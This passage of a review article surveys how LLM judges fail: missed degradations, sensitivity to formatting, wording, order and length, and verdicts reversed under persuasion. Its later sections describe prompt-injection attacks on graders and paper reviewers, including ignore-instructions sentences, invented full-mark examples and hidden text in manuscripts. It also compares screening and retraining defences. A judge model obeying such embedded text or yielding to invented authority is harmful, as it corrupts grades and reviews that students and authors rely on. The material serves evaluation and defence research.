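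Accuracy in the table is agreement with the supplied labels on unmodified items. Repeat flips are verdicts that changed between identical runs, and invariant flips are verdicts that changed after harmless edits. The last column shows how often degradations, MAWILE's term for harmful edits, made the verdict worse. All figures are percentages, and the ranges span results for edits written by two models.

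| Task and judge | Accuracy | Repeat flips | Invariant flips | Degradations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6–56.0 | 2.3–3.2 | 5.7–6.0 | 62.9–65.4 |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0–59.1 | 4.0–5.3 | 11.7–12.2 | 65.4–68.9 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 49.6–51.2 | 0.1–0.5 | 2.4–2.8 | 47.4–53.0 |
| Search Arena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0–62.0 | 5.2–5.3 | 10.5 | not tested |
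| Search Arena, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1–66.1 | 1.6–2.6 | 8.1–8.6 | not tested |
| Search Arena, Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 13.8–16.0 | not tested |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 41.1–54.9 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.6 | 48.6–67.6 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8 | 0.4–0.7 | 3.6–3.9 | 9.2–10.0 |

The more accurate judges detected more degradations, but even a highly accurate judge could miss many of them. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged 96 to 97% of the original maths solutions but detected only 41 to 55% of the degradations. Gemma was about 90% accurate on the original solutions and detected only about 10% of the degradations. This may be because a judge can get most of the original solutions right by checking the final number, which doesn't reveal damage to the working.

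Some of the misses may be defensible, because a pass-or-fail verdict can't register a small loss of quality. MAWILE offers seven kinds of degradation:

- removing the last part of an answer
- breaking a required format
- leaving out or weakening required content
- inserting an unsupported claim
- inserting an inconsistency
- replacing the answer with a needless refusal
- adding a requirement to the question that the answer doesn't meet

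The tool damages only solutions that the judge initially passed, and it counts a detection only if the verdict changes to a fail. A judge should always fail a needless refusal. But a judge that has to decide whether the answer and reasoning are correct can reasonably pass a solution that breaks the format and is otherwise correct, even though it is worse than the original. If two-fifths of the degradations were formatting errors of this kind, a perfect judge would detect only 60%.

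The published GSM8K totals combine different kinds of degradation, so they don't show how many misses are defensible, but not all of them can be. On one of the two sets of edits, DeepSeek detected 67.6% of the degradations and Luna 54.9%, so for at least an eighth of the degradations, DeepSeek detected the damage and Luna did not. Strictness alone doesn't explain this difference, because DeepSeek changed its verdict after fewer than 1% of harmless edits.

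Luna and DeepSeek detected 63 to 69% of degradations on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, where any fall in the score counts as a detection. But in the run that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail, DeepSeek detected none of the format violations.

Accuracy didn't predict stability either. Gemma was the least accurate judge on all three tasks, but it had the fewest invariant flips on MT-Bench and the most on the other two. On MT-Bench it also had the lowest detection rate, much as the rubric prompts in FBI reacted less to both harmful and harmless edits.

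### Stronger judges on research reports

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested larger models on a harder task: judging the work of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with sources. A language model introduced one fault at a time into an agent's reasoning, use of tools or final report, and two people checked each of the 472 pairs of original and damaged work. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the fourteen judges.

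| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

The best rate in each column is the highest among all fourteen judges. Equal scores count as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean a judge did worse than a coin flip. A judge that gave every version the same score would have a rate of zero without ever scoring a damaged version higher. The test dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

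Scoring only the affected part of a report, instead of the whole, raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. For faults in reasoning, both rates rose to about 55%. A small fault affects the score of a long document less than the score of a single passage. A user who doesn't know where the faults are would have to score every passage, which costs more.

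Wang, He and colleagues tested four judges with and without rubrics, and on final reports the rubrics helped all four. Gemini's success rate on whole reports rose from 12.5% with a single overall score to 32.5% with a rubric. These rubrics worked differently from those in FBI, which had an apparently opposite result. Here the judge scored several qualities separately, and the final score was their average. An average can take many more values than a single score, so ties are less likely and a small fault is more likely to affect the result. For faults in the agent's reasoning, the rubric helped GPT-5.4 when it scored the whole record (22.9% to 37.1%) but made little difference to Gemini (25.0% to 24.1%).

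Scoring a whole output sometimes works better than scoring its passages separately. Judges given the whole output were more likely to detect that a report had drifted off topic or that an agent had reflected only superficially on its results.

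## Formatting, wording, order and pressure that change a judge's verdict

Judges that miss real damage may also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to quality. The baseline for testing this is how often a judge flips its verdict on identical reruns, which differs widely between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 to 0.24% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10%.

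### Layout, paraphrase and length of the answer

Dev and colleagues used their Judge Reliability Harness to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on answers with altered layout, wording or length but the same content. On PERSUADE, the judges scored school essays from 1 to 6. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, which cover harmful content and misuse, they mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

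| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer wording | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter wording | 47.5 | not tested | 72.5 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrasing. The averages support this on PERSUADE (42.5% for the three layout changes, 60.0% for paraphrasing) and HarmBench (55.6% and 71.7%), but the reverse is true on FORTRESS (78.3% and 57.5%).

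The identical reruns weaken the conclusion further, because on PERSUADE they matched the expected score less often than most of the altered essays did. The low layout figures there are therefore not evidence that layout mattered. The clearest sign of a layout effect is on HarmBench, where the figure was about 13 points lower than for the reruns, though each test had only about ten items.

Essay scoring was much less stable than yes-or-no judging, partly because a judge had to match one of six scores exactly. The average error, which also reflects how far off the scores were, was 0.8 points for identical reruns, 0.5 for extra spaces, 0.7 for indentation, 0.95 for paraphrases and 1.3 for blank lines. By this measure, paraphrasing disturbed essay scores more than extra spaces or indentation did, but less than blank lines.

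The harness also edits records of software agents at work. Dev and colleagues took 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and edited them to violate the rubric. A reviewer had to correct the edits in 14 of them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 of the 16 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, judged 11 correctly. When the edits instead made transcripts satisfy the rubric, Gemini wrongly failed 4 of 16 and the others wrongly failed 1 each. Opus therefore tended to miss violations, while Gemini tended to report ones that weren't there. Combining the best three judges was no more accurate than using GPT-4o or Llama alone.

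### Wording of the judge's instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. One wording might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The judges received each wording twice, which separates the effect of rewording from ordinary noise:

$$\Delta\text{JSS}=\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}-\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

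The first term is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings. The second is the share that get the same verdict when the same wording is run twice. A negative difference means rewording changes verdicts more often than a rerun does.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Check a statement's accuracy | yes or no | −0.057 |
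| Choose the better answer | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Rewording changed about 18 more coherence ratings per hundred than a rerun did. Much of this difference comes from the five-point scale, which gives ratings more values to move between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank to −0.074. They had set 0.02 as the smallest effect that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only coherence and accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

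A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating in 62.8% of cases across wordings and 63.0% on reruns, a difference of almost zero. The mathematics explains why. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, the expected difference for an item is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

If rewording lowers a judge's probability of "yes" from 90% to 60% on every item, the formula gives −0.09. For a judge without noise that flips on 30% of items, it gives −0.30, even though that judge's share of "yes" verdicts may have changed no more than the first judge's. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge repeats its verdict on fewer than 90% of reruns.

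The same effect appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 was run through an agent program instead of being called directly. Its ΔJSS for coherence shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, but only because its agreement on reruns fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A developer should therefore test a judge in the software that will run it.

Larger models weren't reliably more stable. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to wording than the 14-billion-parameter one on relevance, but less sensitive on preference. The study didn't include OpenAI judges, and no person independently confirmed that the paired instructions call for the same judgment. A program checked only their structure, such as whether they allow the same answers.

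The order of criteria can matter as much as their wording. In one of Hassell and colleagues' MAWILE runs, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of verdicts, while identical reruns changed 4.0%.

Using one fixed prompt makes an evaluation repeatable, but the result may still depend on that prompt. Testing several wordings shows how much. Using a panel of different judges might also help, because different judges seem to be sensitive to different wordings. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges applied reworded versions of a safety policy. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the items whose verdict flipped for at least one judge flipped for both.

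### Order of the answers

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 requests, always with X's answer first. It can tell the answers apart on 60 requests, and each system wins 30 of those. On the other 40 it picks the first answer, so X wins 70 to 30 overall.

Repeating each comparison in the reverse order reveals the bias. X wins on 30 requests in both orders, Y wins on 30 in both orders, and on the other 40 the winner depends on the order. Counting those 40 as ties gives the right result, a draw.

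Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first position. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. One position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a rerun reliability of 0.992. Reruns can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

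The flip rate after a swap also depends on the task. For the 16 judges tested on both benchmarks, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

The layout of the prompt can affect whether a judge favors the first or second answer. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, with all the summaries kept close to a fixed length. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and layout.

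DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the first position 52 times as often as to the second when the article came before the summaries, but stuck to the second 3.6 times as often as to the first when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. The higher flip rates on JudgeBench fit this explanation. However, the same judge's position bias also varies between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict.

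Running both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it is the most dependable remedy. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it assess each criterion separately. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% in every combination of judge and layout. Some of this improvement can come from pairs that the judge now rates equal in both orders, which is a sensible verdict if it can't distinguish the two texts.

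A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's reference verdict on only 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict didn't flip.

### Preference for longer answers

Longer answers often win, but they may deserve to because they contain more. *Length-controlled win rates*, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for the AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2024, estimate how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. Leaving out difficulty, the model is

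$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}=a+b\,d$$

where w is the system's chance of winning, d is the difference in length, and a and b are fitted to the judge's verdicts. If a is 0.20 and b·d is 0.65, the system wins about 70% of the time. Setting d to zero leaves a length-controlled win rate of about 55%.

The correction stops a system from climbing a leaderboard just by writing more. But if longer answers win because they are more complete, b includes that advantage too, so the correction removes credit the system deserved.

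Zarei and colleagues equalised the length of the summaries before judging. Among the original summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After each model rewrote its summaries until they were close to a tenth of the article's length by word count, the longer summary's share fell to 57%. The average difference in length between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. This shows that length, or something that came with it, strongly affected the verdicts. The longer drafts may also have contained more facts, so the result doesn't show that the judges rewarded padding.

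Padding an answer with repeated sentences tests that question more directly, and the small judge in KC's experiment usually rejected the padded copy.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length preference in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between length difference and verdict never exceeded 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries in the Guardian experiment. They caution that they used only one prompt for comparing answers.

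Another reason to doubt the near-zero correlations is that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons Bellibatlu and colleagues considered. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of MT-Bench pairs with a human winner. A judge that agreed 83% of the time, equally often whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, would pick the longer one about 63% of the time. That should produce a visible correlation, so the near-zero figures probably understate how often these judges chose longer answers, whether or not those answers deserved to win.

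### Spelling errors that a judge reads as bias

Researchers also use judges to measure social bias in text that may be full of typos and slang. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such noise changes the result. They started with 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two named employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge had to decide whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither.

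Ryu and colleagues then used rules to add noise to the text and compared each judge's verdicts on the noisy and clean versions. The table gives results at the noise level they consider closest to real user writing, which applies each operation with a probability of 30%. The combined condition adds informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation.

| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral |
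|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

The combined noise would raise the share of answers that Llama classifies as biased from about 45% to 52%. GPT-5.4's share would stay close to 50%, and its few flips in each direction may be little more than normal variation between reruns.

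The proposed explanation is that the judge must read the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, while one legible fragment can be enough to point to one person. Llama's verdicts without noise were split fairly evenly between neutral and biased, so its flips should have gone both ways if noise only made verdicts more random.

"Biased" here means only that the judge thought the answer picked a person. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether this was the person the stereotype would suggest, and no human checked that the noisy answers kept their meaning. A judge might also match a garbled name to one of the options. Any of these mistakes would inflate a measurement of bias. Ryu and colleagues recommend testing the judge on mild, combined noise first. On this evidence, replacing a fragile judge would also help.

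### Challenges after the verdict

A judge can also change its verdict when someone disputes it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between the two answers in each of 100 pairs. Repeating the request changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then argued for the answer the judge had rejected, by expressing doubt, citing experts or giving reasons. This reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when they cited experts.

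In a second experiment, the researchers picked the answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so some challenges supported the original choice. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the recommended answer no more often than after the neutral request (49.4% compared with 51.3%). They must have abandoned recommended answers about as often as they adopted them, so they may have been reacting more to being challenged than to the argument.

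*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models on judging whether texts were unsafe, toxic or written by AI, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. Rerunning a request, adding a random string to it or reordering opposing arguments changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed under pressure. On the five-point scale, most changes counted only if the score moved by at least two points, which partly explains the lower figures.

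| Challenge | Yes/no, after 1 turn | Yes/no, after 10 turns | Five-point, after 1 turn | Five-point, after 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Invented agreement among three reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Another model adapting its arguments | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

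The abstract's range of 25 to 71% for fixed pushback matches the variation across yes-or-no tasks, not across judges. After ten turns of invented agreement, the judges had changed 25% of their verdicts on toxicity and 71% on whether a text was written by AI. For the higher range of 62 to 91% under adaptive arguments, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded.

The judges differed widely. Averaged over the four fixed challenges, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after one turn and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge on harmless changes but the fourth most persuadable under sustained pressure.

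These rates come mostly from deliberately difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the fixed challenges changed 12 to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 18 to 29% on the difficult sample. Adaptive arguments worked about equally well on both samples.

### When a changed verdict is a correction

A judge should change its verdict if someone points out a real mistake. Both studies compare verdicts with trusted labels, counting a change towards the label as a correction and a change away from it as harm. Dutta and Moharir found that 64% of the changes they could check were harmful. In *Jagged Judges*, the figure was 56 to 63% for fixed challenges and 70% for adaptive arguments.

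These figures don't mean that pressure works better on correct verdicts. In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, 68% of the original verdicts were right. The challenges reversed 45% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, so the harmful share was

$$\frac{0.68\times0.45}{0.68\times0.45+0.32\times0.54}\approx0.64$$

Wrong verdicts were more likely to change than correct ones, but there were fewer of them. If verdicts had been reversed at random, 68% of the changes would have been harmful, so the challenges were only slightly better than chance at finding mistakes. Under expert pressure, agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%.

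Labels aren't a perfect test either. In *Jagged Judges*, invented agreement among three independent reviewers changed 27% of yes-or-no safety verdicts where the human annotators had been unanimous, but 37% where they had been split. On split items, a change away from the label may be defensible. It is also reasonable to give such reviewers some weight, and a judge can't detect that a researcher invented them. It is safer to keep anyone with an interest in the outcome from arguing with the judge. If someone finds new evidence, a fresh judge can consider it without seeing the earlier verdict.

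Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a specific error before it changes its verdict, though they didn't test this. They also found that judges' revised explanations had little in common with the originals. They interpret this as rationalisation, but a judge that had found a real mistake would also need a new explanation.

Self-reported confidence did not help identify vulnerable verdicts, because the judges always reported 70 or more out of 100. Disagreement between judges was more useful, as challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine judges also predicted changes better than any judge's consistency on reruns did, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42 in absolute value. Developers can therefore have a person check the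 items on which judges disagree.

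## Text in the answer that addresses the evaluator

Besides arguing with a judge after its verdict, an author can put the argument in the text being scored. The judge receives its instructions, the rubric and the answer as one stream of tokens. Labels or quotation marks around the answer are also tokens, so the author can imitate them. The judge may therefore treat a sentence in the answer as an instruction, such as a demand for full marks, or as evidence for a verdict, such as a claim that the answer meets every criterion. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

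### A line of self-praise

He and colleagues tested this on UniEval in 2022 by replacing news summaries with the stock line of praise and several variants of it.

| Scored text | Overall | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real summary | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.781 |
| Claims to be coherent, consistent and relevant | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.959 | 0.900 |
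| Same, without the claim of relevance | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.814 |
| Denies all three qualities | 0.813 | 0.859 | 0.611 | 0.919 | 0.862 |
| "Yes" several times | 0.729 | 0.459 | 0.796 | 0.887 | 0.775 |
| Summary of another article | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.044 | 0.925 | 0.704 |

UniEval was not trained to follow instructions, so He et al. suspect a more basic cause. A language model tends to continue a text in a way that agrees with what came before. If the scored text already states that the summary is coherent, "Yes" becomes a more natural answer to UniEval's question. The claims also had specific effects, since leaving out the one about relevance lowered the relevance score from 0.900 to 0.814.

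Repeating "yes" didn't work, so putting the right word in the prompt isn't enough. Turning the praise into a denial lowered the overall score by 0.092, with about two-thirds of the drop coming from consistency. But the line that described itself as irrelevant still scored 0.862 for relevance, higher than the real summaries. Agreement with the claim can't explain that score. It may have been high because a sentence about summaries in general didn't resemble any of the damaged summaries that UniEval had learned to reject.

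The stock line was easy to detect with ROUGE-L, which fell from 0.286 for the real summaries to 0.126. He and colleagues suggest using a traditional metric like this as a check. It takes almost no compute, but it needs a reference and mainly catches text that replaces the answer. An otherwise normal summary with an added sentence keeps nearly all of its overlap with the reference. When He and colleagues put the stock line in front of a summary of the wrong article, UniEval's overall score rose from 0.563 to 0.666.

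### Exam answers

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 100 ninth-grade essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's electronic exams and added a sentence to each that told the grader to disregard its instructions and award the top mark. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays on nine criteria, worth up to 3 points each, using a prompt without any protection.

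The sentence raised the total score, which has a maximum of 27, by an average of 6.43 points, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. GPT-4.1's marks for all the ninth-grade essays had averaged about 17.8, which left room for an average gain of about 9.2 points. If the sample was typical, the sentence produced about 70% of that possible gain. The experiment covered only one model and one sentence.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*, tested five graders on 30 questions, with 100 student answers to each. The questions covered essay writing, chemistry, earth science and artificial intelligence. They imagined a student who hasn't seen the questions or the rubric and so has to prepare one text that works everywhere. They tried three kinds:

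- short handwritten claims, for example that the rubric had changed
- text that another model refined by trial and error, using the marks as feedback
- 32 invented grading examples in which every answer got full marks, whatever its quality

On average, the inserted text raised the mark in 56.9% of cases. Any rise counted, so some of these may be ordinary variation, although each mark was an average over five runs. Llama-3.1-8B gave every answer a higher mark when a handwritten claim was added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for fewer than 10% of answers in each of the four datasets, and machine-refined text raised its marks just as rarely.

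The invented examples were much more effective against Claude. Many legitimate grading prompts include graded examples to show the model how strict to be, and the invented ones look the same. They also contain no explicit command that a model could learn to refuse.

### Paper reviewers

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. A person would see a harmless notice on the page, while software that extracted the text would read the instruction. The table shows the percentage of papers whose rating rose, among those that a model had originally rated below 8 out of 10.

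| Reviewer | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 59.2 | 12.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Most of the increases for the Gemini models were large enough to matter. Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of 63 to 69% of these papers to at least 8, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 did so for no more than 5%. GPT-5.4 also gives lower scores, so its papers may have needed larger increases to reach 8. The low rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku could partly reflect ordinary variation between reviews, since the study has no figures for repeated reviews of unchanged papers.

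Gemini 3 Flash rated 37 to 100% of papers higher, depending on which of five differently worded instructions was used. The instruction's position also mattered, but repeating it didn't strengthen the effect. A model that is unaffected by one instruction may therefore still be affected by another.

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write text to insert into each paper, rewarding it whenever an open-weight reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, raised its rating of the paper. The study then tested the method on other reviewers, using 300 papers. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 5.56 to 6.17, and the share of rejected papers it would have accepted rose from 33% to 52%. Gemini 3 Flash was far more vulnerable. Its average rating rose from 5.24 to 7.41, and the share of rejected papers it would have accepted rose from 20% to 84%.

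Averaging several reviews from the same model offers little protection. DeepReviewer writes four reviews of each paper. In an analysis of 140 papers, the inserted text reduced the typical spread between the four ratings from 0.88 points to 0.09. Nearly all the ratings became 6, just enough for acceptance, although the wording of the reviews varied as much as before. Such agreement might be a useful warning sign, but Xin and colleagues didn't test this.

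### Hidden instructions in real manuscripts

Some researchers had already hidden instructions to language models in their papers. In July 2025, *Researchers hide AI prompts in papers* (Nikkei Asia, 2025) reported such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. According to The Japan Times, the authors had used white text or extremely small type. One of the papers, which Smithsonian Magazine dated to December 2024, contained hidden text addressed to language-model reviewers.

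These findings show that authors attempted manipulation, but not that any reviewer's model read the text or changed its rating. We also can't infer how common the practice was from the 17 papers, because a search for known phrases misses instructions with other wording.

*AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST* (The Korea Daily, 2025) reported that a KAIST associate professor who had co-written one of the papers called the commands inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. KAIST said it would draw up guidelines on AI use. Waseda, by contrast, defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI, according to The Decoder. That defence would be stronger if the hidden text only revealed that a reviewer had used a model, but an instruction to praise the paper also benefits its author.

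The Decoder reported that Springer Nature allowed some use of AI in peer review at the time, while Elsevier prohibited it. Conferences have since become more explicit. Li, Xiong and colleagues note that ICLR 2026 classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML 2026 lets reviewers use models under one of its two policies. Where reviewers are allowed to use models, hidden text can also mislead those who follow the rules.

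### Warnings and screening

The simplest defence is to tell the judge which part of the prompt is the answer and not to follow any instructions in it. Karjus and colleagues suggest this and human oversight, but didn't test either. Li, Filippov and colleagues compared warnings in the prompt with PIGuard, a separate model that screens answers for inserted instructions before grading. The table shows the percentage of answers whose mark still rose.

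| Grader | Handwritten claims: warning | Handwritten claims: screening | Invented examples: warning | Invented examples: screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3 | 22.2 | 56.3 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 4.1 | 84.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 18.2 |

The warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale on average, but they left most graders easy to manipulate. This isn't surprising, because a warning is just more text in the same input. The warning's position may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the answer reduced the model's attention to the inserted text by 54.5%, compared with about 30% for warnings placed after the answer. This comparison covers one small model, and attention is only an indirect sign of influence.

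Screening worked much better, but the figures assume that an answer PIGuard flags will get the mark it would have received without the inserted text, so someone has to remove the text and grade the answer again. PIGuard caught 94% of the answers with handwritten claims, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 4 in 1,000 honest ones. If 10 students in 1,000 cheated this way, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 4 others. A person should therefore check each case before anyone accuses a student.

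Screening models can also miss unfamiliar tricks. PIGuard's detection rate fell to 78% for answers with invented examples. A second screening model, OSS-Guard, detected 96% of answers with handwritten claims but only 3% of those with invented examples.

### Screening and retraining for long papers

Xin and colleagues compared defences for DeepReviewer. In the table, weak papers are those the conference rejected and good papers are those it accepted.

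| Condition | Weak papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted text, no defence | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| Inserted text, no defence | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Inserted text, screening with PromptGuard 2 | 10.6% | 88.1% |
| Inserted text, one round of retraining | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Inserted text, repeated retraining (SafeReview) | 38.2% | 33.7% |

A warning in the instructions left the share of weak papers accepted at 43.6%.

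The papers in this comparison contained inserted text, so PromptGuard was often right to flag them. The 88.1% therefore doesn't show how often it flags honest papers, although Xin and colleagues take the figure as evidence that screening blocks far too many papers. PromptGuard rejected good and weak papers at almost the same rate (88 and 89%) because the rule gave every flagged paper the lowest rating. This is a good argument against automatic rejection, particularly if someone other than the author could have added the text.

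SafeReview retrains the reviewer to write the same review whether or not a paper contains inserted text. The model that writes the inserted text then adapts to the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats. This removed roughly half of the increase in accepted weak papers that the inserted text caused. The reviewer did no worse on clean papers, and the share of good ones it rejected fell from 45.9% to 36.7%. The main drawback is the training, which took eight high-end processors and requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

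### Comparing the text with the page

Unlike a visible sentence in an essay, hidden text is missing from an image of the page, so comparing the image with the text can expose it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) added manipulative text to 50 rejected papers and compared four review systems before and after. Their own system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 and receives each paper as both text and page images, detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers and treated it as a serious ethical violation in most of those cases.

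The system's average rating rose by only 0.26 points, compared with 1.32 for a competing system, AI Reviewer. But it missed 42 of the 50 insertions. The changes in rating varied widely between papers, and the penalties for the insertions it detected probably offset large increases elsewhere. Teo and colleagues credit the page images and the system's close analysis of each paper before reviewing it, but they didn't test the two separately.

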